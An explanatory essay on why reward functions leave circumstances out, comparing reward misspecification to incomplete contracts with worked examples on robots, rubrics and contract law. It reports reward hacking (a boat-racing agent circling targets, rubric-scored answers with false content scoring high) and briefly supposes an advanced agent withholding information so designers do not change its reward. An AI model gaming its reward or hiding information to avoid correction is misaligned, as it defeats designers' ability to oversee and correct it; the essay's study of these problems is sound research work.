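# Why reward functions leave circumstances out: limited foresight, the cost of detail, and rewards that cannot be implemented

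## What does it mean for a reward function to leave circumstances out?

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and engineers train or program an AI agent to make the total as large as it can. It is the standard way to give an agent a goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward function usually fits the circumstances its designer had in mind, but it can lead to very bad behavior in others. Designers fail to foresee some circumstances and decide that covering others would take too much effort. Sometimes they know what they want to reward, but no known method can implement it. Economists and lawyers explained gaps in contracts in much the same way decades before anyone applied the idea to AI.

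A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where a robot stands, say, and where the boxes are. An action is whatever the agent does next, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the notation of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the agent's goal is to choose the policy π that maximises

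V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. Nothing else enters the comparison between policies. If the designer cares about something and R does not change with it, that thing has no influence of its own on which policy wins.

The designer is the person or organisation that writes, trains or approves the reward. For a simple robot, the designer may write a few lines of code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three other ways to produce a reward for language models: human feedback on responses, automatic checks of answers in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria for a second model to score.

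The specified reward, or proxy, is the rule that the agent actually receives. The intended reward is the set of values that the designer wanted that rule to express, and usually nobody has written it down in full. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces the whole problem of AI alignment to the difference between the specified reward and what people value, counting users and bystanders as well as the designer. That difference includes disagreements between people, which no single designer could remove by writing a more detailed reward. Omissions appear even in the narrower difference between what a designer wrote and what the same designer wanted.

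### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's retelling, the robot learns its route in a room without obstacles, and the vase appears on that route only after deployment, so the designer can't see it when writing the reward. This makes the designer's task much harder than in the 2016 version, where a careful person could notice the vase by looking around the room.

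Suppose the specified reward is one point per box, and a round trip takes ten seconds by the direct route or twelve seconds by a detour around the vase. In an hour the robot can move 360 boxes if it drives straight through, breaking the vase on the first trip, or 300 if it goes around, so the specified reward favours driving through. Suppose also that the designer, if asked, would have counted the broken vase as a loss of 500 points. The intended reward then favours the detour, by 300 to −140, as it would for any loss above 60 points. The robot would break the vase even to save much less time, because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, an agent whose objective covers only the task may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on that task.

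The vase is a contingency, a circumstance that might arise and would change which behaviour the designer wants. An omission is a contingency in which the specified reward does not reflect the intended reward because nobody provided for that circumstance. Until the contingency arises, the omission does no harm and does not show in the robot's behaviour, so the robot performs perfectly in the empty room.

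The agent itself can also create a circumstance that the reward function leaves out. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the specified reward in a way the designer did not intend.

### A number where nobody made a decision

A reward function returns a number for every state and action the agent meets, including those the designer never considered, and the learning algorithm treats that number exactly like all the others. Leaving a circumstance out therefore doesn't create a blank, as it can in a contract. If an event occurs that a written agreement has no term for, the parties can see the gap and negotiate or go to court.

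Breaking the vase neither adds nor subtracts a point. A designer who had thought about vases and concluded that they were worthless would have written the same function, so we can't tell from the function whether the designer overlooked the vase or judged it worthless. This is what Amodei and colleagues mean when they say that an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest.

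A circumstance the reward function leaves out often adds zero reward, but not always. If one of the boxes is holding up a shelf, the rule of one point per box rewards the robot for bringing the shelf down. If the reward function is a trained model, its output in an unfamiliar case depends on patterns in its training examples, and may be high or low for no reason the designer would endorse. In all these cases the omission works as an unintended instruction, often to treat something as unimportant and occasionally to bring it about.

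The same thing happens in the training of language models. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics written by language models. Each criterion carries positive points for content an answer should include or negative points for an error it should avoid. The basic score is the sum of the points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points, so a false or dangerous sentence that matches no criterion does not change it. The team collected 12,147 cases in which the answer that the rubric scored highest lost to a lower-scoring answer when a judge compared the two without seeing the rubric. In a third of these cases, the high-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered. Because the team collected only failures, this fraction does not apply to answers in general.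 In one such case, a market-entry report treated the entire addressable market as the firm's own revenue and recommended immediate entry, yet it scored 0.68 and the answer the judge preferred scored 0.32.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items. They found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% went to checking that content was true or to ruling something out. Rubrics tilt this way because, as they observe, one can list the facts an answer should include, but the ways it can become misleading or subtly false are much harder to list.

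A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. Nor does a single fixed penalty for breaking the vase suit every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes the robot is carrying contain medical equipment for trauma patients, so that nobody cares about a broken vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred to the people who need the equipment.

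### Contracts that look complete

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that sets out what is due in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it as the ideal solution to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to carry out a task. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives with the principal's objective whatever happened. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward function that gave the right reward in every possible state.

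Real contracts fall short of this even when they look finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", which names the goods, the quantity, the date and the price. Read literally, it requires the farmer to deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the pea crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas arrive rotten, though the parties probably intended neither.

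Whether this counts as an incomplete contract depends on the definition. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design*, explain that lawyers call a contract incomplete when it fails to describe the parties' obligations in some state of the world. Economists call it incomplete when it fails to provide the efficient obligations in some state, even if it provides obligations in every state. Their example is a promise to deliver a blue widget on a fixed date for $10,000. The promise is "obligationally complete" because it has no gap. But if the widget turns out to cost more to make than it is worth to the buyer, the contract requires a wasteful trade, so it is "informationally incomplete", which is the economist's sense. Scott and Triantis find it hard to explain why parties would leave gaps in their obligations, since one broadly worded term can close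 them at trivial cost.

A reward function is obligationally complete by construction, so it can be incomplete only in the economist's sense. It is therefore more like the contract for peas than a contract with a missing page. After the hurricane, however, the farmer can telephone the buyer, and a court may find an implied term, which is an unwritten obligation that forms part of a contract by law or custom. The robot in the example has only the reward number to go on.

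### Reasons for the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collected the reasons that economists and legal scholars give for incomplete contracts and paired each with a reason for misspecified rewards, meaning specified rewards that differ from the intended ones. The list below slightly expands their wording.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: the parties cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality: the designer cannot either, and harmful side effects follow |
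| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design |
| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe a variable clearly, or prove it to the enforcer | Non-implementability: the reward poses an unsolved learning problem |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on the reward |
| Planned completion by a third party in a dispute | Planned completion by a third party |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding and reward preservation |

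The last three rows cover incompleteness that is useful to someone. A designer may plan to revise the reward later or have someone else complete it, or may hide information from a system so that it learns better (adversarial blinding). More speculatively, an advanced agent may withhold information so that its designers don't change its current reward.

The first three rows cover omissions that a designer would prefer to avoid. Bounded rationality means the limits on what people can imagine, work out and compare. In this case, the designer never thinks of the vase. Drafting cost is the time and effort needed to find, evaluate and write down a contingency. Here the designer knows that offices contain fragile objects but decides not to spend a month listing them. Non-implementability means that no known method can express, measure or train on the reward the designer wants. "Do not damage anything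 that people here care about" is a plausible example.

In contracts, the counterpart of a reward that cannot be implemented is a term that depends on something the parties can observe but not verify, meaning that they cannot prove it to whoever enforces the contract. Katz (2005), in *Contractual Incompleteness*, gives the example of an experienced trader who can tell that a supplier has delivered substandard goods when the defect is not apparent to a nonspecialist. A clause about that defect would be of little use in court, so the parties may leave it out.

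Katz also argues that the right response to an incomplete contract depends on why it is incomplete, and the same seems true of rewards. A reminder would have been enough for the designer who forgot about vases, but it would not help one who lacks the budget to add detail, and more money would not help one who needs a method that does not exist. The first two reasons overlap, since a designer who had paid for another week of thinking might have thought of the vase.

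Leaving out a circumstance differs from making an ordinary mistake in the reward. If a programmer types a minus sign by accident and the robot loses a point for every box, it will misbehave even in the empty room the designer had in mind, and a test run will expose the error. An omission passes that test because it matters only in circumstances the designer didn't consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers think of some training scenarios and make sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those, and then the agent encounters a new one, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. A robot with a perfect reward function could also hit the vase, if poor training data had left it with false beliefs about the room. Amodei and colleagues class that failure separately.

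### A thesis to test

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from the parallel with contracts that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than an accident. They drop that sentence from the condensed 2019 conference version, but still urge researchers to regard misspecification as fundamental and not merely a product of poor engineering.

The argument for this is an analogy, supported by examples and by decades of work on contracts. It does not measure how often rewards go wrong. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which itself draws on contract theory to design rewards for language models, describes the earlier work as mostly a conceptual framework. Researchers can check whether the problem is "routine" by counting how often it occurs. Whether it is "largely unavoidable" is harder to check, because that depends on what designers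 could achieve with more time, more money or better tools. Evidence that modest extra effort closes most of the gaps that matter would count against it.

Even if the thesis is right, it does not establish how much omissions matter. Any environment with enough things in it will contain something the designer did not provide for, but the agent will often never come near it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes agents that pursue their main objective while preserving their ability to pursue others. It says that misspecification may be inevitable given current abilities, "but it need not be disastrous".

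## Why can designers not foresee every circumstance?

Bounded rationality goes back to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 proposed replacing the perfectly calculating chooser of economic theory with one who has limited information and ability to calculate. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to contracts in 1975, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extended it to rewards, whose designers "did not (and perhaps could not) think of everything". This can happen in at least three ways. Designers may know every feature that matters but lack the time to review the combinations, or they may never think of a feature. They may also picture a case clearly without having worked out what the agent should do.

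### Too many combinations

Suppose the situations a box-carrying robot can meet differ only in thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether a vase stands on the route, whether anyone is in the room, and whether the boxes are urgent. Each feature doubles the number of situations, so there are 2³⁰ of them, or about 1.07 billion. A designer who reviewed one every second without stopping would need 34 years. Ten more features would raise the total to about 1.1 trillion and the time to almost 35,000 years.

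Nobody writes a separate reward for each of the billion cases, and often nobody needs to. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, thirty numbers determine the reward in every case. If a feature's effect can also depend on one other feature, the designer needs another 435 numbers, one for each pair. Allowing for every group of three adds 4,060 more.

That is manageable for a designer who knows which features interact, but usually nobody knows this in advance. A designer could list both the vase and the urgent medical equipment and still get the combination wrong by setting the penalty for the vase without picturing the emergency. A computer can generate the billion situations quickly, but the designer still has to judge how good or bad each one is.

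### A feature nobody thought of

The designer in that example had the right thirty features, but economists who study unforeseen contingencies ask what happens when the list is too short. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use the term for possibilities that a person does not think of when making a decision, even if the person could have thought of them with more time. They distinguish this from considering an event and giving it zero probability. Suppose somebody remarks that the event might or might not happen. This should not affect a person who has already considered the event, because the remark carries no information, but it can change the decision of someone who hasn't.

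In their small example, a person can spend some money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti. It may or may not rain, and there may or may not be a revolution in Haiti. The payoffs are:

| Choice | Both rain and revolution | Rain only | Revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

The person has thought about rain but not about revolution, and so sees only two states, "rain" and "no rain", each of which combines two columns of the table. The person can still value the umbrella and the savings correctly, because their payoffs depend only on the weather. But the investment could pay either −100 or 10 in each state, and the person has to choose one number. Dekel and colleagues discuss one proposal, that people who haven't thought of a revolution act as though there will not be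 one, so the person would choose 10.

Suppose rain is as likely as not. The umbrella is then worth 5.5 on average, saving is worth 4 and investing appears to be worth 10, so the person invests. If a revolution in fact has probability q, regardless of the weather, investing is worth 10 − 110q, which is less than the umbrella's 5.5 once q exceeds about 4%. If q is 10%, investing loses 1 on average, and the umbrella would have been the best choice.

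The robot's designer made the same kind of mistake. A description that records only the positions of the robot and the boxes is the same whether or not a vase is on the route, and the designer chose the reward for a clear route.

An obvious remedy is to reserve a small probability ε for "something I have not thought of". Let V be the value of a route in the circumstances the designer has listed, and k the value of whatever happens otherwise. The designer then compares

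(1 − ε) V(direct) + εk with (1 − ε) V(detour) + εk.

The term εk is the same for both routes, so the faster, direct route still ranks higher for any ε below 1. To reverse the ranking, the designer would have to give the direct route a lower k or a higher ε than the detour. The designer would need some reason to think the direct route is riskier, and a description without vases or anything like them doesn't provide that reason.

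The standard mathematical model of knowledge cannot represent a person who has overlooked something, because in that model people who do not know a fact always know that they do not know it. A basketball fan who missed a game, for example, knows which result is missing. But a fan who has never thought of the league opening a franchise in Toulouse does not know whether it will, or even that this is an open question.

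Dekel and colleagues prove that dropping the requirement that people know what they don't know is not enough to repair the model. Suppose the fan is unaware of the Toulouse franchise and therefore also unaware of his unawareness. By their definition, someone who is unaware of something does not know that he does not know it, so the fan does not know that he does not know of his unawareness. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific thing, so "the fan does not know of his unawareness" is true in every possible state. The standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so the fan must also know this, which is a contradiction.

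They suggest this is roughly because the model uses a single set of states for both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own. The usual notation for rewards has a similar limitation. A designer writes R(s, a) for the states they have in mind, and the formula doesn't distinguish those from the states the robot will meet.

Some missing features are harmless. A commuter choosing a route to work does not consider roadworks, ambulances and petrol stations individually, and Dekel and colleagues point out that this makes no difference if the commuter can estimate each route's travel time well. Similarly, a reward for arriving early covers every cause of delay without naming any. Omitting the vase is a problem because people care about it for its own sake, and breaking it does not change the number of boxes delivered.

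### Longer lists

A designer who responds to each surprise by adding to the list may never finish it. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy considered how to give a program common-sense knowledge as logical sentences, such as the conditions for crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. He could add many more conditions, until the rule became almost impossible to apply, and somebody would still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

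He illustrated it with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, and points out that nobody said there wasn't one. Once the questioner rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. The solver is then told the intended solution, and objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

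McCarthy thinks that assigning probabilities does not answer this solver. People think of the normal case first and usually don't list possible outcomes that include the bridge and the sea monster, so they have nothing to assign the probabilities to.

McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that nothing can prevent the boat from crossing the river except things whose existence follows from the facts it has. If someone then mentions a leak, it withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. This is safe in a puzzle, which by convention mentions everything relevant. McCarthy writes that on a real river bank the conclusion is only a hypothesis, correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A designer who tests a robot in an empty room and deploys it in an office makes much the same assumption, usually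 without noticing.

McCarthy gives examples but does not prove that every list must be incomplete. An incomplete list can also be good enough, since sea monsters are rare and a designer can stop when the remaining dangers are unlikely enough. In *Unforeseen contingencies*, however, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002) model people who understand an event and know its probability and consequences, but can mention only a finite number of its features. Any description they write leaves out some features that noticeably affect how well they can expect to do. So in principle even a designer who understands a danger perfectly may be unable to write it down in full.

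### Planning for the unknown

People sometimes discover possibilities they had not considered, and *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how their beliefs might then change. In the paper's model, each state assigns one possible consequence to every action the person knows about, so two actions and two consequences give four states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine. In the paper's example, Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

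If the discovery is a third action, each of the four old states splits in two, making eight. Something like this happened in OpenAI's boat race, where the boat circled the targets, an action the designers had not considered.

Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot handle such discoveries, because it rules possibilities out and never adds new ones. Under Karni and Vierø's assumptions, the old states keep their relative probabilities when a new consequence appears. Suppose they had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the person now gives the five new states a total of 20%. The old ones fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. *Reverse Bayesianism* offers no way to predict the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's first probabilities come from either. This is a fair defence of their theory, but designers still have no way to estimate in advance how much they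 have missed.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends the approach to people who become aware of a possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time, as the designer does on hearing the vase break.

People who suspect that their list is incomplete can also prepare by keeping their options open. The economist David Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, gave this reading to a model he had published in 1979. A diner chooses a menu today and a dish from it some months later. The value of menu x is

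V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where U(b, s) is how much the diner will enjoy dish b if their tastes turn out to be s. For each possible s, the diner picks the best dish on the menu, and the formula adds up the results. Suppose that in one state fish is worth 2 and meat nothing, and in the other the reverse. A menu with only fish scores 2, a menu with only meat also scores 2, and a menu with both scores 4. A diner who was certain to want fish would gain nothing from the longer menu. Preferring it therefore reveals doubt about the future, and the diner does not have to name a single event that might cause a change of mind. By the same reasoning, a designer who expects surprises should be willing to pay for the ability to revise the reward later.

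In Kreps's model, different sets of future tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, remove this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries over dishes. They leave open whether the diner foresees these tastes or only behaves as if she does. The difference matters for contracts, because Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs need not foresee the physical events behind them.

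Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a consequence called "none of the above", with its own probability and utility. They imagine a choice between an established medication and a new one that is more effective in tests but might have side effects nobody has imagined. Suppose, for example, that success is worth 10, failure is worth nothing, and the patient fears an unknown side effect enough to value it at −50. The old medication succeeds 60% of the time and has no unknown side effects, so it is worth 6. The new one succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 8 − 50p, where p is the chance of an unknown side effect. The patient should choose the old one if p is above 4%.

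Allowing for the unknown changes the decision here because the patient has reason to think one option is more likely to bring a surprise. A designer might likewise have reason to prefer routes the robot has used before. But a single number has to represent the patient's attitude to everything unimagined, good or bad, and neither that number nor p is based on knowledge of any particular side effect.

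It isn't obvious that anyone could observe a difference between not knowing what might happen and not knowing how likely an event is. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues wondered whether anyone could make that distinction precise. Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, later made it precise by looking at people's choices over time.

### Cases without a settled answer

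Designers do not know everything that might happen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw the same handicap in lawmakers who write general rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he calls it "relative ignorance of fact" and describes a second handicap, "relative indeterminacy of aim".

His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The lawmakers have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and have decided that peace and quiet is worth excluding them. Then a child turns up with an electric toy car. The lawmakers have not decided whether to give up some quiet for the pleasure of children with toy cars, because the question has not come up before. Now they have to choose between the two interests, and in choosing they make their original aim more definite.

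A designer who overlooked the vase will probably know the answer as soon as somebody mentions it, but the lawmakers still have to decide on one after they have seen the toy car.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) seem to exclude such cases in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they assume that people could in principle specify their own preferences given enough time. They attribute all uncertainty about the designer's true reward function to a lack of time. Before starting work, the designer does not know which piece of code would express their preferences. Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty, and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the world.

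This assumption allows averaging over the answers the designer might reach. In the earlier example, the detour around the vase was better if the designer would count the loss of the vase as more than 60 points. A designer who has not had time to think might see a 20% chance that the right figure is 500 and an 80% chance that it is zero. The expected loss is 100 points, so the robot should take the detour.

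If the designer has no settled preference, the 20% can at most be a forecast of what the designer will decide, because there is no existing answer that could be correct. The decision may depend on when somebody asks and how they describe the case. Two designers who begin with the same values might decide differently without either being mistaken. It is also impossible to say how far the specified reward departs from the intended one in such a case, since the intended reward has no value there yet.

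The reward function still returns a number in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and the agent acts on it. Hart made a similar criticism of judges who fix the meaning of a word once and for all, writing that they settle future cases in advance, "but also in the dark".

Hart and Marklund's team may disagree less than this suggests. Hart thought aims are indeterminate because people cannot anticipate every case. He believed lawmakers could provide for everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew every combination. "Sufficient time" might therefore include the time to imagine every case and decide each one, although thirty features would already require a billion decisions. The resulting preferences would then be partly a product of the exercise, and could have been different.

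This may not matter much for Marklund and colleagues' purpose, which is to define catastrophe. Their example is losing everything that human activity has built up over history, and few designers would need to think for long to know that they don't want that.

### "Avoid damage"

A designer could try to avoid these difficulties by writing broader instructions. "Avoid damage" covers the vase, the electrical socket and the walls without naming them, as well as objects that nobody has invented yet. Lawmakers do the same when they require a "fair rate", a "safe system" of work or "due care". Broad instructions are a good, though limited, way to handle features that nobody thought of.

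But somebody has to apply the broad term. Hart explains that when a legislature requires safe systems of work, it may leave an agency that knows the industry to decide what counts as safe. In cases of negligence, a court decides afterwards whether a person took due care. For a robot in training, something has to turn "damage" into a number straight away. If the designer programs a definition, they have to list the fragile things again. If they use a trained model instead, they rely on it to detect damage in cases that its training may not have covered.

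Defining damage as "whatever the designer would object to" does not help either. McCarthy noticed the same difficulty with the rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, which literally means only that the boat can cross unless it can't. He still found the rule useful because it prompts the reasoner to plan on using the boat. "Avoid damage" could similarly help an agent that already has a good idea of what people regard as damage.

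Lawyers disagree about how much the words of a rule can settle by themselves. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart argued that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. On this view, a smashed vase is clearly damage, while a scuff on the floor is open to argument. Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome on its own, so even judging the vase would require some understanding of what the instruction is for.

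Even if everyone agrees on what counts as damage, the designer must still decide how much delay to accept to prevent it. Drivers who must take due care face the same question. Hart observes that stopping to look and listen is almost no burden, unless the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. If the penalty for damage is very high, the robot may not move at all, because moving could scuff the floor. If the penalty is low, the robot will drive through the vase. The broad term therefore doesn't remove the problem of combinations, because the right penalty depends on the other circumstances.

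Hart also explains why some general rules work well. A rule against killing succeeds because hardly anything outweighs a human life, and the few exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to describe. By that standard, "do not injure anyone" is a promising instruction for a robot that carries boxes, but "avoid damage" is weaker because ordinary work constantly causes minor damage, which people accept for many different reasons.

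## When do designers leave out circumstances they could have covered?

A designer who has thought of the vase, and who knows how to write a penalty for breaking it, may still decide to leave it out to save effort. Economists analyse the same choice in contracts as a comparison of costs and benefits. A contingency is worth covering if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that it arises, L is the loss that covering it would prevent, and c is the drafting cost. If the contingency can arise every time the agent does its job, the expected losses add up, and the condition for N runs is N × p × L > c.

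Suppose somebody leaves a vase on the robot's route in one run out of 10,000, and a broken vase costs $200. The expected loss is 2 cents a run. Adding a penalty for breaking vases would cost $4,000, mostly for vase detection and testing. The penalty would pay for itself after 200,000 runs, or about five and a half years at 100 runs a day. A developer who plans to replace the robot in three years should leave the penalty out, and that decision is reasonable even if a vase later breaks.

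Whether a developer includes the penalty also depends on who bears the losses. If the vases belong to customers who recover only a tenth of their losses from the developer, the developer's expected loss is 0.2 cents a run, and the developer recovers the cost of adding the penalty only after 2,000,000 runs. Between 200,000 and 2,000,000 runs, the developer saves money by leaving the penalty out, even though including it would save money for the developer and customers combined.

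Both calculations treat the probability of a broken vase as fixed by the building, but it also depends on the route the robot learns. The figure of one in 10,000 came from watching a robot that kept to the corridor. Suppose there is a showroom full of vases beside the corridor, and cutting through it saves two seconds a trip. Training favors whatever behavior earns more reward, so it may well produce a robot that takes the shortcut and breaks a vase in one run out of ten. The expected loss is then $20 a run, and the penalty, which costs $4,000 to add, pays for itself after 200 runs, or two days. Even a developer who bears only a tenth of the damage would recover that cost after 2,000 runs.

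In the contract calculation, signing doesn't change the probability of a hurricane. Training, however, can change how often an agent encounters a circumstance its reward omits. The designer therefore needs the probability after training, which can't be observed when writing the reward. One clue to whether it will change is whether the agent would gain anything from that circumstance. Past frequency is a fair guide to the risk that a visitor puts a vase in the corridor, because that doesn't depend on what the robot has learned, but it is a poor guide to how often the robot will take a shortcut that increases the specified reward.

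### One term for many circumstances

The drafting cost c is hard to define. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, describes the model in Dye's (1985) *Costly Contract Contingencies* as assuming a fixed cost for each contingency that the contract includes. He also reports an objection from the economists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that a well-formulated contingency may cost little to include, and that it isn't clear why the cost should rise in proportion to the number of contingencies.

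The objection applies to rewards too. Once a robot can detect breakage, one line of code can penalise breakage in a billion situations, but adding an exception for medical emergencies might take months because the robot needs some way to recognise an emergency.

Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, also assumes a fixed cost per term, but lets one term cover many contingencies. In his example, a seller can use any of four materials, and conditions are normal with probability 80% and difficult with probability 20%. The joint payoffs to buyer and seller are:

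| Conditions | Material A | Material B | Material C | Material D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| Difficult | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The parties would like D in normal conditions and C in difficult ones. If each term costs 2 to write, a contract with both terms is worth 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 − 4 = 16. A contract that always requires D needs only one term and is worth 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 17.2. The parties choose the shorter contract, although they know it will give them the wrong material a fifth of the time. The second term would add only 0.2 × (12 − 8) = 0.8, which is less than the 2 it costs to write. If terms cost 0.2 each, the longer contract would be better, because it would be worth 19.6 and the shorter one 19.

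The parties can also leave a gap for a court to fill. If they know that a court would choose C in difficult conditions, they can write one term for normal conditions only and get 18, more than either of the other contracts gives them. Shavell thinks courts should also sometimes override a clear term. Someone renovating a kitchen may specify an oak floor without qualification but not want oak in the 3% of cases where, say, a shortage delays it by six months. A court could infer from the word "oak" that this person would accept another hardwood, such as maple.

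Shavell proves that the best method of interpretation is always better than enforcing contracts exactly as written, as long as interpretation costs nothing, because it lets people write less. He adds that parties should be able to mark any term they want enforced to the letter with an "I really mean it" option. A learning algorithm in effect treats every line of a reward function as if it were marked this way. Someone ordering an oak kitchen floor can leave out what should happen if the oak doesn't arrive, because the contract can be interpreted to allow maple, but a designer who leaves a similar gap in a reward function can't rely on interpretation to fill it.

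### Rigid rules and discretion

*Costly Contracting in a Long-Term Relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2003) describes two ways to shorten a contract, rigidity and discretion. In its example, an airport wants a guard to search a passenger's bag if and only if the bag is red. A contingent clause describes both the action and the circumstance. A rigid clause describes only the action, so the guard searches every bag or none. Under discretion, the contract has no clause about searching, and the guard decides. When writing costs are large, the parties leave the least valuable tasks to discretion, use rigid clauses for tasks of middling value, and write contingent clauses only for the most valuable ones.

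To see why, suppose it costs 2 to describe the action and 2 to describe the circumstance, which occurs 80% of the time. Battigalli and Maggi assume that the guard always prefers the opposite of what the airport wants, so an empty clause is worth nothing. If doing the task correctly is worth v, a contingent clause is worth v − 4 and a rigid one is worth 0.8v − 2. The empty clause is best when v is below 2.5, the rigid clause when v is between 2.5 and 10, and the contingent clause when v is above 10.

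A rigid reward might subtract points whenever the robot comes within a metre of anything on the floor. This protects the vase without a vase detector, but it also makes the robot avoid a sheet of paper. Similarly, a rubric for medical answers might subtract points from every answer that does not advise seeing a doctor, even when the question is how to spell a drug's name.

Reusing criteria is a milder form of rigidity. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, uses rubrics for whole occupational roles and adapts them to individual tasks. Each task inherits 60–70% of its criteria from the role's rubric, which cuts the time needed to write a rubric from about four hours to about 35 minutes. However, a criterion that suits the role in general may not suit every task.

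A reward leaves the agent free to choose anything that does not affect the score. The comparison with the guard is misleading here, because a trained agent's goals are not generally the opposite of its designer's. The agent does whatever increases the rest of its reward. The robot's designer can safely leave out which of two equally fast and equally empty corridors to use, but leaving out the showroom is dangerous because the shortcut saves time, even though the robot gets no reward for breaking vases.

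### The cost of thinking

The cost-benefit rule is partly circular. To apply it to vases, a designer must first think of vases and estimate how often they will break and what they are worth, which may be most of the work of covering them. Shavell acknowledges the same problem in his model, where the parties work out the best contract for free but pay to write it down.

Tirole directly studies the cost of thinking. He borrows Benjamin Klein's distinction between "ink costs", the costs of writing a contract, and "search costs", the costs of thinking through its implications. His model concerns contingencies that are foreseeable but not foreseen, such as a rise in the price of oil that the parties to a contract did not consider.

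In his model, a buyer and a seller start with a standard design, which turns out to be wrong with probability ρ. The buyer can think before signing, at a cost T(b), where b is the probability of discovering the flaw if there is one. If the buyer misses it, correcting the design later costs an extra a. The efficient amount of thinking satisfies

T′(b) = ρa,

which means that the buyer should continue until the next bit of thinking costs as much as it can be expected to save. Suppose a reward has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and fixing it after release would cost $50,000 more than fixing it now. If another hour of review raises the chance of finding the flaw by two percentage points, that hour is worth 0.1 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $100.

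Buyers in Tirole's model usually think more or less than is efficient before signing. A buyer who discovers the flaw after signing needs the seller's help to correct it, and the seller can charge a high price, which gives the buyer a private reason to think harder beforehand. If the correction itself is free, any thinking beforehand is wasted for the two parties together, but the buyer still does some. If the correction is expensive, buyer and seller share the expense, so the buyer has too little reason to prevent it.

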